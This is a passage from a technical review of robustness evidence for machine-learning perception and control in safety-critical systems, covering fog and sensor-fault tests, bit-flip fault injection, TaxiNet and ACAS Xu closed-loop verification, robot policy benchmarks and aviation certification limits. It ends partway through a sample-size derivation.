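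Average performance also falls more smoothly than individual results. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the average scores of four recent detectors fell steadily as mixed corruptions became more severe. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests crowd-counting models, found the same for each of 23 corruptions but warns that the pattern need not hold for every image or model. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that, in models that answer questions about images, stronger corruption can move some wrong answers toward the right one while damaging correct ones.

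The severity scale may also be a poor guide to how much a fault affects a particular detector. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, raised 12 camera faults from zero to full severity in steps of 0.1 and measured a small YOLOv8 detector on images from KITTI, another driving data set. Five of the faults, including glare and sensor noise, never lowered the detector's score by 20% of its original value. Under defocus blur, the score did not fall steadily as severity increased.

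### Lost and misaligned sensors

Ideally, a system that combines cameras and LiDAR should do no worse after losing its cameras than a LiDAR-only system. Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) tested this on nuScenes in *UP-Fuse*. The task was to assign every LiDAR point to an object or surface, scored by panoptic quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Version with LiDAR only | Version with both sensors | Same version after camera loss |
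| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Without camera images, every camera-LiDAR model did worse than its LiDAR-only version, although Mohan and colleagues had trained all of them with missing camera images. UP-Fuse had the smallest drop, scoring 1.2 points below its LiDAR-only version. It estimates how unreliable the image features are and gives less weight to the less reliable ones. Mohan and colleagues designed UP-Fuse and also retrained its competitors, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

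They also rotated the assumed alignment between the cameras and the LiDAR by up to 5 degrees to mimic the effect of a knock or a loose mount. The losses grew with the angle, reaching 8.3 points for IAL and 4.4 for UP-Fuse at 5 degrees. The severity also depends on which sensor has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) compared a turned LiDAR with a turned camera, keeping the angle between the two sensors the same. Detection suffered mainly when the LiDAR had moved, since detectors rely on it to locate objects.

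The number of failed parts is a poor measure of how serious a fault is, because the effect also depends on which sensor fails. When Liu and colleagues removed two, four and five of the six cameras, the effect on their detectors was fairly small. Removing 8, 16 and 20 of the LiDAR's 32 beams did much more harm. In *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector trained with occasional sensor loss kept 85% of its mAP without any cameras but only 67% without LiDAR.

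Combined faults can also reduce performance more than their separate curves suggest, which a developer who tests one fault at a time would miss. Liu and colleagues found that losing only cameras or only part of the LiDAR's readings had little effect. When both happened together, performance fell substantially because each sensor had been compensating for the other.

### Flipped bits

Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers study the effect with fault injection, in which they run a neural network, flip a bit in one of its weights or intermediate values, and compare the output with the fault-free output. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that injecting faults in software is less realistic than exposing a chip to radiation, but much cheaper and possible before the final hardware exists.

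The effect of a flip depends on how the computer stores numbers. A common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup>

The effect of flipping one bit in a weight depends on the bit's position and the weight's original value. If the weight is 0.5, flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which then outweighs every other term in the next layer's sums. If the weight is 4, flipping the same exponent bit makes it almost zero, which often has little effect on the network's output. Bires and colleagues use this dependence to estimate failure rates from up to 72 times fewer fault injections than an earlier method needed.

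In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of a bit flip depends on its position, using 16 models that included several image classifiers. Each test flipped the bit at one position in every number of an array inside the network. With 32-bit numbers, flipping any one of the 15 lowest bits worsened performance by less than 1%. The damage grew with position through the higher fraction bits, and performance collapsed when exponent bits were flipped.

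*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which flipping one chosen exponent bit in an image classifier's weights reduced its accuracy by over 90%. Networks that store weights as small integers have no exponent bits, and in another experiment it took about 13 chosen flips to bring such a network's accuracy close to zero. Both experiments simulated attacks on chosen bits, so random faults will usually do less damage.

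#### A smooth average from sudden failures

Engineers often plot accuracy against the bit error rate, the probability that any given bit flips. The resulting curve can look gradual even if each run either works or collapses. Suppose that a network has *n* critical bits, that flipping any of them ruins the output, and that each flips independently with a small probability *p*. The probability of a collapse is then approximately

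*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*np*</sup>

If a network has a million critical bits, 1% of runs collapse at an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, 10% at 10<sup>−7</sup> and 63% at 10<sup>−6</sup>. If the network is 90% accurate when it works and useless otherwise, its average accuracy falls from 89% to 81% and then to 33%. No run would be 81% accurate, because each one either works or collapses. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports this pattern for a language model at a low error rate, where most runs stayed reasonably accurate but some fell to almost zero.

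Object detection gives a similar result. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) flipped bits in the intermediate values of the Faster R-CNN detector on KITTI images. The usual average scores changed by less than 0.1%, but a single flipped bit made the detector lose more than 30% of its correct detections in 0.7% of images. In a separate test on a video sequence, permanent faults created false objects that covered up to about 83% of the image area.

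The injected faults are a simplification of real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) studied errors in graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks. Excluding special patterns such as values reset to zero, single-bit flips made up at most 40% of the corruptions, and the exponent bits were the least affected. Tests that flip one bit at random may therefore hit the exponent too often and miss faults that damage several bits at once. Exponent flips are still dangerous, but these tests are weak evidence of how often they happen.

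### Situations absent from training

Fog density and camera rotation can be measured on a scale, but unfamiliar objects cannot be ordered in the same way. A detector trained to recognise a fixed list of classes has no correct label for a sofa on the road, so it may ignore the sofa, classify it as a car, or mark it as part of the road. Without a scale relating unfamiliar objects, the detector's response to a sofa is little help in predicting its response to a fallen tree, and results for those two objects cannot be interpolated to a third.

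A failure rate over many new cases is the natural substitute for a curve. Dario and colleagues tested runway detection on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were absent from the training images. They also made 15 altered copies of the test set, one for each of five corruptions at three levels, so they could vary place and image quality separately.

For a claim about new runways, the sample size is closer to 79 than to 2,212, because images of the same runway share its markings and surroundings. Even if the 79 were a random sample of the world's runways and a detector worked on all of them, the developer could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3.7% of other runways. Test runways are rarely a random sample. The developer would also need to decide how many missed images count as failure on a runway.

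Mohan and colleagues trained the same four models on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. LiDAR works in the dark, so the LiDAR-only versions provide a baseline. Three of the models scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower with cameras than without, although cameras had helped them in the ordinary test. The fourth, UP-Fuse, scored 64.3 with cameras and 64.2 without.

The night result for UP-Fuse is weaker evidence about unseen conditions than it looks. Its training method recolours some camera images to match other data sets, including Dark Zurich, a collection of night scenes. The model may therefore have learned from images with night-time colours, even though its training included no real night scenes. The test was also small and contained no buses, construction vehicles, trailers or traffic cones, so it provides no evidence about how the model performs on these objects at night.

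### Larger and newer models

Newer image classifiers often lose less under noise and blur. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared several on ImageNet pictures.

| Model | Clean images | Shot noise | Motion blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 56.3% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.5% | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| DeiT | 84.6% | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 73.5% | 67.2% |
| CLIP | 68.3% | 44.1% | 38.6% |

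Under motion blur, ResNet-50, a 2015 design, loses 33 percentage points, DeiT loses 14 and DINOv2 loses 17. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, loses 30, only slightly less than ResNet-50. These models differ in size, design and training data, so the table does not show that size caused the differences. They also predate the largest models of 2026.

In driving, the most accurate detector is not always the most robust. Liu and colleagues tested six detectors under various disturbances. The newest, Is-Fusion, had the highest score on undisturbed data, 74.0 out of 100, and kept 62% of it on average when disturbed, or about 46 points. The older CMT scored 72.9 and kept 67%, or about 49 points. CMT used larger images, which may have helped.

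Developers can't rely on a larger model for protection against hardware faults, because the evidence on model size conflicts. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that larger image models were more vulnerable to random bit flips. *The Weight of a Bit* lists a test in which larger models with 8-bit weights withstood electromagnetic pulses better than smaller ones. The results may differ because a larger model has more critical bits at a given error rate, but also more redundancy to absorb non-critical faults.

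### Whether gains carry over

Most of the improvement from training on one fog density carries over to another. In the FogDrive tests, a LiDAR detector trained only on light fog scored 0.755 in dense fog, compared with 0.764 for one trained on dense fog. Training on a mixture of densities usually worked better than training on one, even with about the same amount of data.

Training against one disturbance can also improve robustness to another. Mohan and colleagues trained UP-Fuse to rely less on unreliable camera features by changing the brightness, contrast and colours of images and by removing some images. They did not train it with cameras shifted relative to the LiDAR, but it still tolerated misalignment better than the other models. A plausible explanation is that both kinds of fault make the camera features less useful, and the model learned to respond to that shared effect.

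There is less reason to expect a benefit without such a shared effect. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a driving model while it operates. Averaged over six models, the method removed 58% of the error that heavy fog had added to the planned path, but only 26% for snow and 25% for a change of brightness. DeepInteraction, one of the detectors in MSC-Bench, did better than the baseline on some disturbances and worse on eight of the 16. There is also no obvious reason why training on foggy images would protect a network against a flipped exponent bit.

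### From synthetic to real conditions

Most of these curves come from artificial disturbances, because researchers cannot produce real weather of a chosen severity, such as fog with exactly 100 metres' visibility. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked how well such tests predict performance in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. For many models that label each pixel of a street scene, they measured the correlation between scores on synthetic corruptions of medium severity and scores on photographs taken in those real conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the synthetic scores predict the differences between models perfectly.

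| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow well, but synthetic fog explains only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (a correlation of 0.349, squared). Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. The poor result for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images brighter. The standard fog corruption ignores distance, whereas FogDrive's fog thickens with distance, so the weak correlation may not apply to FogDrive. Panwar and colleagues still advise developers to check their results against real measurements.

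Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models overall. That seems fair for choosing between models, but a high correlation does not show that the losses are the same size. If every model lost ten points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect, but the real loss would be three times what a developer relying on the synthetic results would expect.

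### What an average can hide

Mean average precision gives every object class equal weight, so it cannot distinguish a complete failure on one class from a slight decline on all of them. If a detector scores 0.70 on each of ten classes and heavy rain reduces its score on cyclists to zero without changing the others, the mean falls to 0.63, the same as if every class had lost 0.07.

Objects without labels don't affect a detector's score. FogDrive labels only cars, vans, trucks and similar vehicles, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in its scenes without scoring lower.

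Averaging over severity levels hides sudden drops in the same way. Liu and colleagues summarise each disturbance by the share of performance that a detector keeps, averaged over three severity levels. A detector that keeps 95%, 94% and 40% gets the same result as one that keeps 80%, 76% and 73%. The first would be better in mild conditions but dangerous in severe ones. Developers can avoid these problems by reporting each class and level separately, though a rare class then needs many more test images for a reliable score.

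### What the curves imply for the four views

Robustness to fog can be expressed as a degree, because fog can be measured in physical units and average performance usually changes steadily with it. Developers still need more test points where the performance curve bends, as it does for LiDAR in dense fog. For flipped bits, the probability of a collapse in performance is more informative than average accuracy. For new objects and places, robustness can only be expressed as a failure rate over a sample, and the reliability of that rate depends on the quality of the sample.

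The fog results also support treating poor robustness as a gap in the specification. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air but only 0.272 in dense fog. Training on dense fog instead raised the dense-fog score to 0.647, close to the clear-air score. But a new requirement cannot restore laser returns that the fog has absorbed, so the sensible change in that case is to narrow the operating conditions or add another sensor. In FogDrive, adding radar, which fog barely affects, improved a combined detector at every fog density, though only by about one point.

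Pass-or-fail requirements fit hardware faults better than weather. Engineers can list every bit position and use error-correcting memory, which repairs any single flip in a stored word. The usual scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, and a tester can verify that it works without knowing the network's correct output. Mubarik and colleagues propose leaving the harmless low-order bits unprotected to reduce this overhead. For weather, a single test at the limit does not show how close the detector is to a steep drop in performance.

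The camera-loss results support relying on the surrounding system to handle faults. If a car kept a separate LiDAR-only version of IAL and switched to it when the cameras failed, its score would be 77.0 instead of 72.4. This fallback would also beat UP-Fuse after camera loss, but it would require storing and testing another model. A monitor can easily detect a dead camera, but at dusk the cameras still deliver valid images, and the engineer would need to know how dark it must be before using them does more harm than good. Tests run only in daylight and at night cannot locate that point.

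## How errors grow or fade when a learned component controls a machine

Most perception tests run a detector on images recorded or simulated in advance, so its outputs don't affect the next image. When a learned component steers a machine, each output changes what the camera records next. This closed loop can cancel an error or enlarge it, so a developer can't tell from accuracy on a fixed set of images whether the machine will stay on course.

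### A taxiing aircraft with wrong estimates

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. From the images of a wing-mounted camera, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models the loop with three equations:

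*p* ← *p* + *v* · Δ*t* · sin *θ*

*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*) · Δ*t* · tan *φ*

*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

*p* is the distance from the centreline in metres, *θ* is the heading error and *φ* the steering angle, both in degrees, and *v* is the speed, 5 metres per second. Δ*t* is the time between corrections and *L* is the distance between the front and rear wheels. The table assumes that *L* is 5 metres, that the controller makes one correction a second, that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and that only the estimate of *p* is wrong.

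| Error in the estimated position | What the aircraft does |
| --- | --- |
| 5 m for one second, then none | Drifts 0.6 m and is back within 10 cm after 15 seconds |
| 3 m, switching sides every second | Stays within about 25 cm of the centreline |
| 1.8 m, always to the same side | Settles 1.8 m from the centreline |

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The network that is wrong by 3 metres every second meets this requirement because its errors switch sides, so the controller steers the aircraft back the other way before it has moved far. The network with a steady error of 1.8 metres fails because the controller keeps steering until the estimated distance is zero, which leaves the aircraft 1.8 metres from the centreline, on the side opposite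 the error.

In this loop, a bounded error leads to bounded behaviour. If the position error never exceeds 1 metre, the aircraft never strays more than about 1.02 metres, whatever the order of the errors. The loop therefore has input-to-state stability, the property described earlier. Proving that the network's position error always stays below 1.4 metres, and that its heading estimate is exact, would be enough to prove Boeing's requirement. But nobody can prove such a limit for every image a camera might take.

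The limit may also fail because of the loop itself. Suppose that, with the aircraft on the centreline, the network places it 0.5 metres too far to the left, and that this error grows by *k* metres for every metre the aircraft moves to the right. The aircraft then settles where the estimate is zero:

*p* = 0.5 / (1 − *k*)

The aircraft settles 0.5 metres off the centreline if *k* is 0, 1 metre off if *k* is 0.5 and 2.5 metres off if *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, it never settles and leaves the runway. Developers who collected most of their images near the centreline would measure an error of about 0.5 metres and might be satisfied with it. But a steady error takes the aircraft to where they have the fewest images, and the error is likely to grow fastest there.

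### Tests and proofs on TaxiNet

A closed-loop test evaluates a whole run instead of a single image. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a search that found sequences of image disturbances that steered a camera-guided aircraft off the taxiway. Further analysis traced these failures to understandable weaknesses in the network. The paper stresses that local robustness, or the network's stability under small changes to a single image, does not address closed-loop safety. The taxiing example suggests why, since a small error that is acceptable in one image can be dangerous if it pushes the aircraft the same way in every image.

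*SAVER* (2024) reports a statistical test of TaxiNet. The simulated aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise disturbed every pixel. The aircraft did not meet the requirement to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres with a probability of at least 90%. The method needed 381 runs to estimate a probability to within ten percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

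With perfect estimates, the loop in the example would bring the aircraft within about 20 centimetres over the same distance, so the likely cause is the estimates rather than the steering rule. If the noise was independent from frame to frame, the loop should have averaged out much of its effect. The noise therefore probably shifted the network's estimates to one side as well as scattering them.

The 2021 verification study aimed to prove that the aircraft will not leave the runway and that the controller guides it toward the centre. It puts an image generator in front of the steering network, as in the taxiing tasks of the verification competition. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that, to make this feasible, the study's developers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 and replaced the original generator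 with a smaller network that imitates it. The steering network therefore receives 128 numbers instead of 216,000. As in the competition, a proof covers ranges of position and heading, but only in scenes that the generator can produce.

#### Day and night

Lighting is one condition that matters here. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, uses the public TaxiNet data. The developers of the data had trained separate networks for different lighting conditions and one network for all of them. The table gives the squared error on test images, combined over position and heading.

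| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all four conditions does better at night than the one trained only on night images, but its error at night is still more than four times its error in the afternoon. These figures come from stored images, so they do not show whether the aircraft would stay on the centreline. A squared error mixes two things that the loop treats very differently:

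mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

A steady position error of 2 metres adds 4 to the squared error and puts the aircraft outside Boeing's limit, while rapid scatter that adds the same amount would barely move the aircraft. Developers who want to predict closed-loop behaviour from test images should therefore report the average error separately from the squared error, for each lighting condition and each part of the runway. Paul and colleagues also argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft.

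### Near collisions in ACAS Xu

Proofs can cover much more when a network receives a few numbers instead of an image. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was originally designed around a very large table of rules. Developers compressed the table from an early prototype by a factor of about 1,000, into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks gives one of five instructions: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

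Researchers have often used these networks to test verification tools, but mostly by checking properties of a single output, for example that the network commands a turn when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Aircraft can still collide when such a property holds, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft moves and on later instructions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters.

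They worked backward from every possible near collision, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the near collision. If repeating this step leaves no earlier states, the near collision cannot happen. If it instead reaches a state in which the aircraft are still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, the system has failed to prevent the near collision.

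Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, because they could not run the networks on infinitely many states. At first they rounded to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave about 1.27 million groups of near collisions to check. They replayed each failure on the original networks without rounding, and if it did not recur, they rounded more finely and tried again.

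The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found near collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute.

| Own speed (feet per second) | Other aircraft's speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Near collisions in the original system |
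| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | A near collision in the original system, at 964.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Proof that none occur, with rounded inputs |
| 200 | 185 | Proof that none occur, with rounded inputs |

In one case, the system's own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction, but the network received them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale, so a stability test that makes small changes to the numbers would not treat the two inputs as neighbours.

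Random simulation is much worse at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two kinds of flight. Batches averaged about 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in every 21 million encounters, when they started at different altitudes. In the near collisions that started at different altitudes, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964.

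#### What the proof leaves out

The proof for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second covers every approach angle and every speed of the other aircraft. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof has little relevance to most unmanned aircraft. It also applies only if the system rounds its inputs in flight the same way as in the analysis. Bak and Tran consider such rounding attractive for certification, because the network then behaves like a large table that engineers can check entry by entry.

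The analysis also checked for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each come 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 500-foot zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that engineers could extend the method to continuous time. The proof would still not cover sensor noise, delayed turns or an intruder that manoeuvres.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verifies the safety of two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. According to Bak and Tran, a related analysis of HorizontalCAS can account for sensor uncertainty and slow pilots, but it fixed the speeds of both aircraft and still took 227 hours of processor time. With current methods, engineers seem to have to choose between covering many operating conditions under ideal assumptions and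 covering only a few under realistic ones.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, describes three kinds of formal verification: checking limits on outputs, checking stability, and verifying how a closed loop containing a neural network behaves under disturbances and uncertainties. The handbook cites suitable mathematical methods for all three, but warns that verification becomes difficult for any model more complex than a simple academic example. It therefore recommends confirming the conclusions with sampling. For ACAS Xu, proof and sampling revealed very different failures.

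### How much change a trained controller can take

TaxiNet's controller is a handwritten formula, but a controller can also be learned. In reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes, a controller improves by trial and error in a simulator, where it receives a reward for good behaviour. A real machine never matches its simulator exactly. Its tyres may grip less, or its motor may respond more strongly, so the controller chooses actions suited to a slightly different machine.

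Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define how much of this a controller can withstand. They describe a machine by a list of parameters *δ*, with *δ*<sub>0</sub> for the values used in training. The controller's tolerance is the largest set Δ such that

for every *δ* in Δ, every possible run with parameters *δ* meets the requirement

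"Tolerance" here means a range of changes, whereas elsewhere in robustness research it means an accepted loss of performance. A controller does not tolerate a given *δ* if even one run in a billion violates the requirement. Zhang and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for later work.

One example is a small simulated car that drives between two boundaries and must stay below a speed limit. Two parameters scale the effect of its steering and speed commands. With the values used in training, the car stays between the boundaries, but with other values it can drive erratically and cross one.

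Calculating the whole tolerance is intractable because it would require checking every run for every combination of parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the smallest parameter change that causes a failure. They score each run by its margin, the smallest distance to a limit during the run. If the speed limit is 3 metres per second and the car's top speed is 2.5, the speed margin is 0.5. A negative margin means a violation. For each set of parameters, an inner search looks for the run with the lowest margin. An outer search uses these results to choose new parameters, giving priority to violations close to the training values. They also compare the worst run under the changed parameters with the worst run under the original ones, because a different path can indicate a coming failure before the margin does.

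The table gives the normalised distance of the nearest failure each method found, for four of the six systems tested. Each method could run 10,000 simulations per attempt.

| System | Existing single-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with path comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Moon lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circular course | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
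| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |

In the remaining two systems, comparing paths gave slightly worse results than the plain two-layer search.

These searches can find failures, but they cannot guarantee that a controller is robust. Each failure sets an upper limit on the controller's tolerance, and a better search may lower that limit. A developer who had used only the existing method would have credited the car on the circular course with about twice the tolerance it has, and would have found no fault with the moon lander, which fails after a very small change. A claim that a learned controller tolerates some range of conditions therefore means little without a description of how thoroughly someone searched for failures. The searches also cover only the parameters that the engineers chose to vary.

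### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robot controllers are vision-language-action policies (VLAs), single networks that map camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", directly to arm movements. No separate controller corrects a VLA's errors, so it can only correct them through its own next action.

A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats these tasks while varying the camera position, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. According to *Libra-VLA* (2026), the camera moves and turns by random amounts, the arm starts in a different pose, and the light changes in strength, direction and colour.

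The table gives success rates for four policies from 2026. *RoboSeed* (2026) covers ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) presents the policy of the same name. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces w²VLA, and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces MCF-Proto.

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Different starting state | Lighting changed | Objects rearranged |
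| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |
| w²VLA | 88.6% | 9.8% | – | 87.0% | 67.3% |
| MCF-Proto | – | 69.7% | 66.0% | 98.3% | 82.1% |

Moving the camera does much more harm than changing the light. A plausible reason is that a moved camera, like the steady error in the taxiing example, shifts every image in the same way for the whole run, so each movement of the arm is wrong in a similar direction. The 2025 benchmark paper attributes these failures to errors in locating objects. w²VLA lost only half a percentage point under sensor noise, which changes from frame to frame. But two older policies in the same comparison lost about 15 and 20 points under noise, so the small loss is not a general rule.

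A developer also cannot tell from the original scores which policy will do better when conditions change. ABot-M0 and ΔWAM differ by only 1.4 points on the original tasks, but ΔWAM's success rate is 35 points higher than ABot-M0's with a different starting state and 21 points lower with rearranged objects. ΔWAM's training method gives more weight to errors in the directions that affect the robot's actions, which may help the policy recover from an unfamiliar pose, but the method does not teach it where to reach when the objects have moved.

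The *RoboSeed* study warns that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so its scores do not prove that a policy is inherently weaker against one kind than another. A larger camera shift, for example, would give a lower score. The tests are also simulations that record only whether the robot completed the task, so a run that ends with the arm hovering beside a cup would count the same as one that ends with the cup on the floor. These results are good evidence that a success rate of 98% can fall to 60% after an ordinary change, but they do not establish any limit on what the robot does when it fails.

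### Assurance from the rest of the aircraft

Where no proof covers the learned component, engineers again depend on the system around it. The FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, covers a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and considered uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. The project assessed verification and validation methods and two protections that work during flight. The first, run-time assurance, is the monitored switch to a safer function described earlier. The second, contingency management, decides what the aircraft does after something goes wrong.

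The report finds that engineers need better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models, and that assurance and certification must advance significantly before such models can support safety-critical functions. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. These conclusions fit the results for ACAS Xu and TaxiNet, where the available proofs apply only under restricted conditions or to simplified images.

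Paul and colleagues' report, published a month later, describes how such protection might work in a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate unit with an input filter and a neural network like TaxiNet's. A conventional flight management system combines the three results and directs the autopilot. The system needs assurance level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

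The report identifies two ways the network can fail. It can give a wrong estimate for a disturbed image, or the filter can reject an unfamiliar image and leave the system with no estimate. For the whole system, losing all estimates is as serious as receiving misleading ones, because an aircraft that has just landed still has to steer.

To limit the harm from wrong estimates, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The report does not specify the cycle length. If it were one second, as in the taxiing example, a steady error of 3 metres would carry the aircraft past Boeing's 1.5-metre limit after six seconds, four seconds before the announcement. An aircraft that has just touched down also moves much faster than 5 metres per second. Designers therefore have to derive the permitted delay from an analysis of the closed loop.

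Comparing the three units would not detect an error that they share. If all three contain the same network, darkness could shift their estimates to the same side by similar amounts. Their estimates would then be similar, and the autopilot would steer the aircraft away from the centreline without an alarm. An independent source, such as satellite navigation, could reveal the error, as in the experimental taxiing system described earlier.

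## Turning a degree of robustness into a decision to approve

An aviation authority eventually has to approve or refuse a system, however well its designers limit the effect of a network's errors. Robustness is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how robust a component must be to be approved. The authority can set a separate limit for each condition instead of combining fog and glare on a single scale, because it does not have to rank detectors. The limits still need a justification, and the applicant has to show that the component meets them.

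### Pai's limit for the sign detector

Pai derives a limit on how often the No Entry sign detector may miss a sign from the harm a miss could cause. Because pilots remain the main protection, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10<sup>−3</sup> per flight hour. Other faults can also stop the alert, so the safety assessment gives the learned component only part of this allowance, 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so halving this share gives a target of at most 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> missed signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

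The component classifies 12 images on each approach to a sign. This number depends on a top taxi speed of 30 knots, a reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a detection distance of up to 85 metres. At that speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

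Post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the component misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

*P* = ∑<sub>*i* = 7…12</sub> C(12, *i*) · *p*<sup>*i*</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result equals the target of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> when *p* is about 0.124. To add a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. At a rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, a quarter of the target.

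The developers then have to show that the true miss rate is low enough, using a limited number of test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality for this:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

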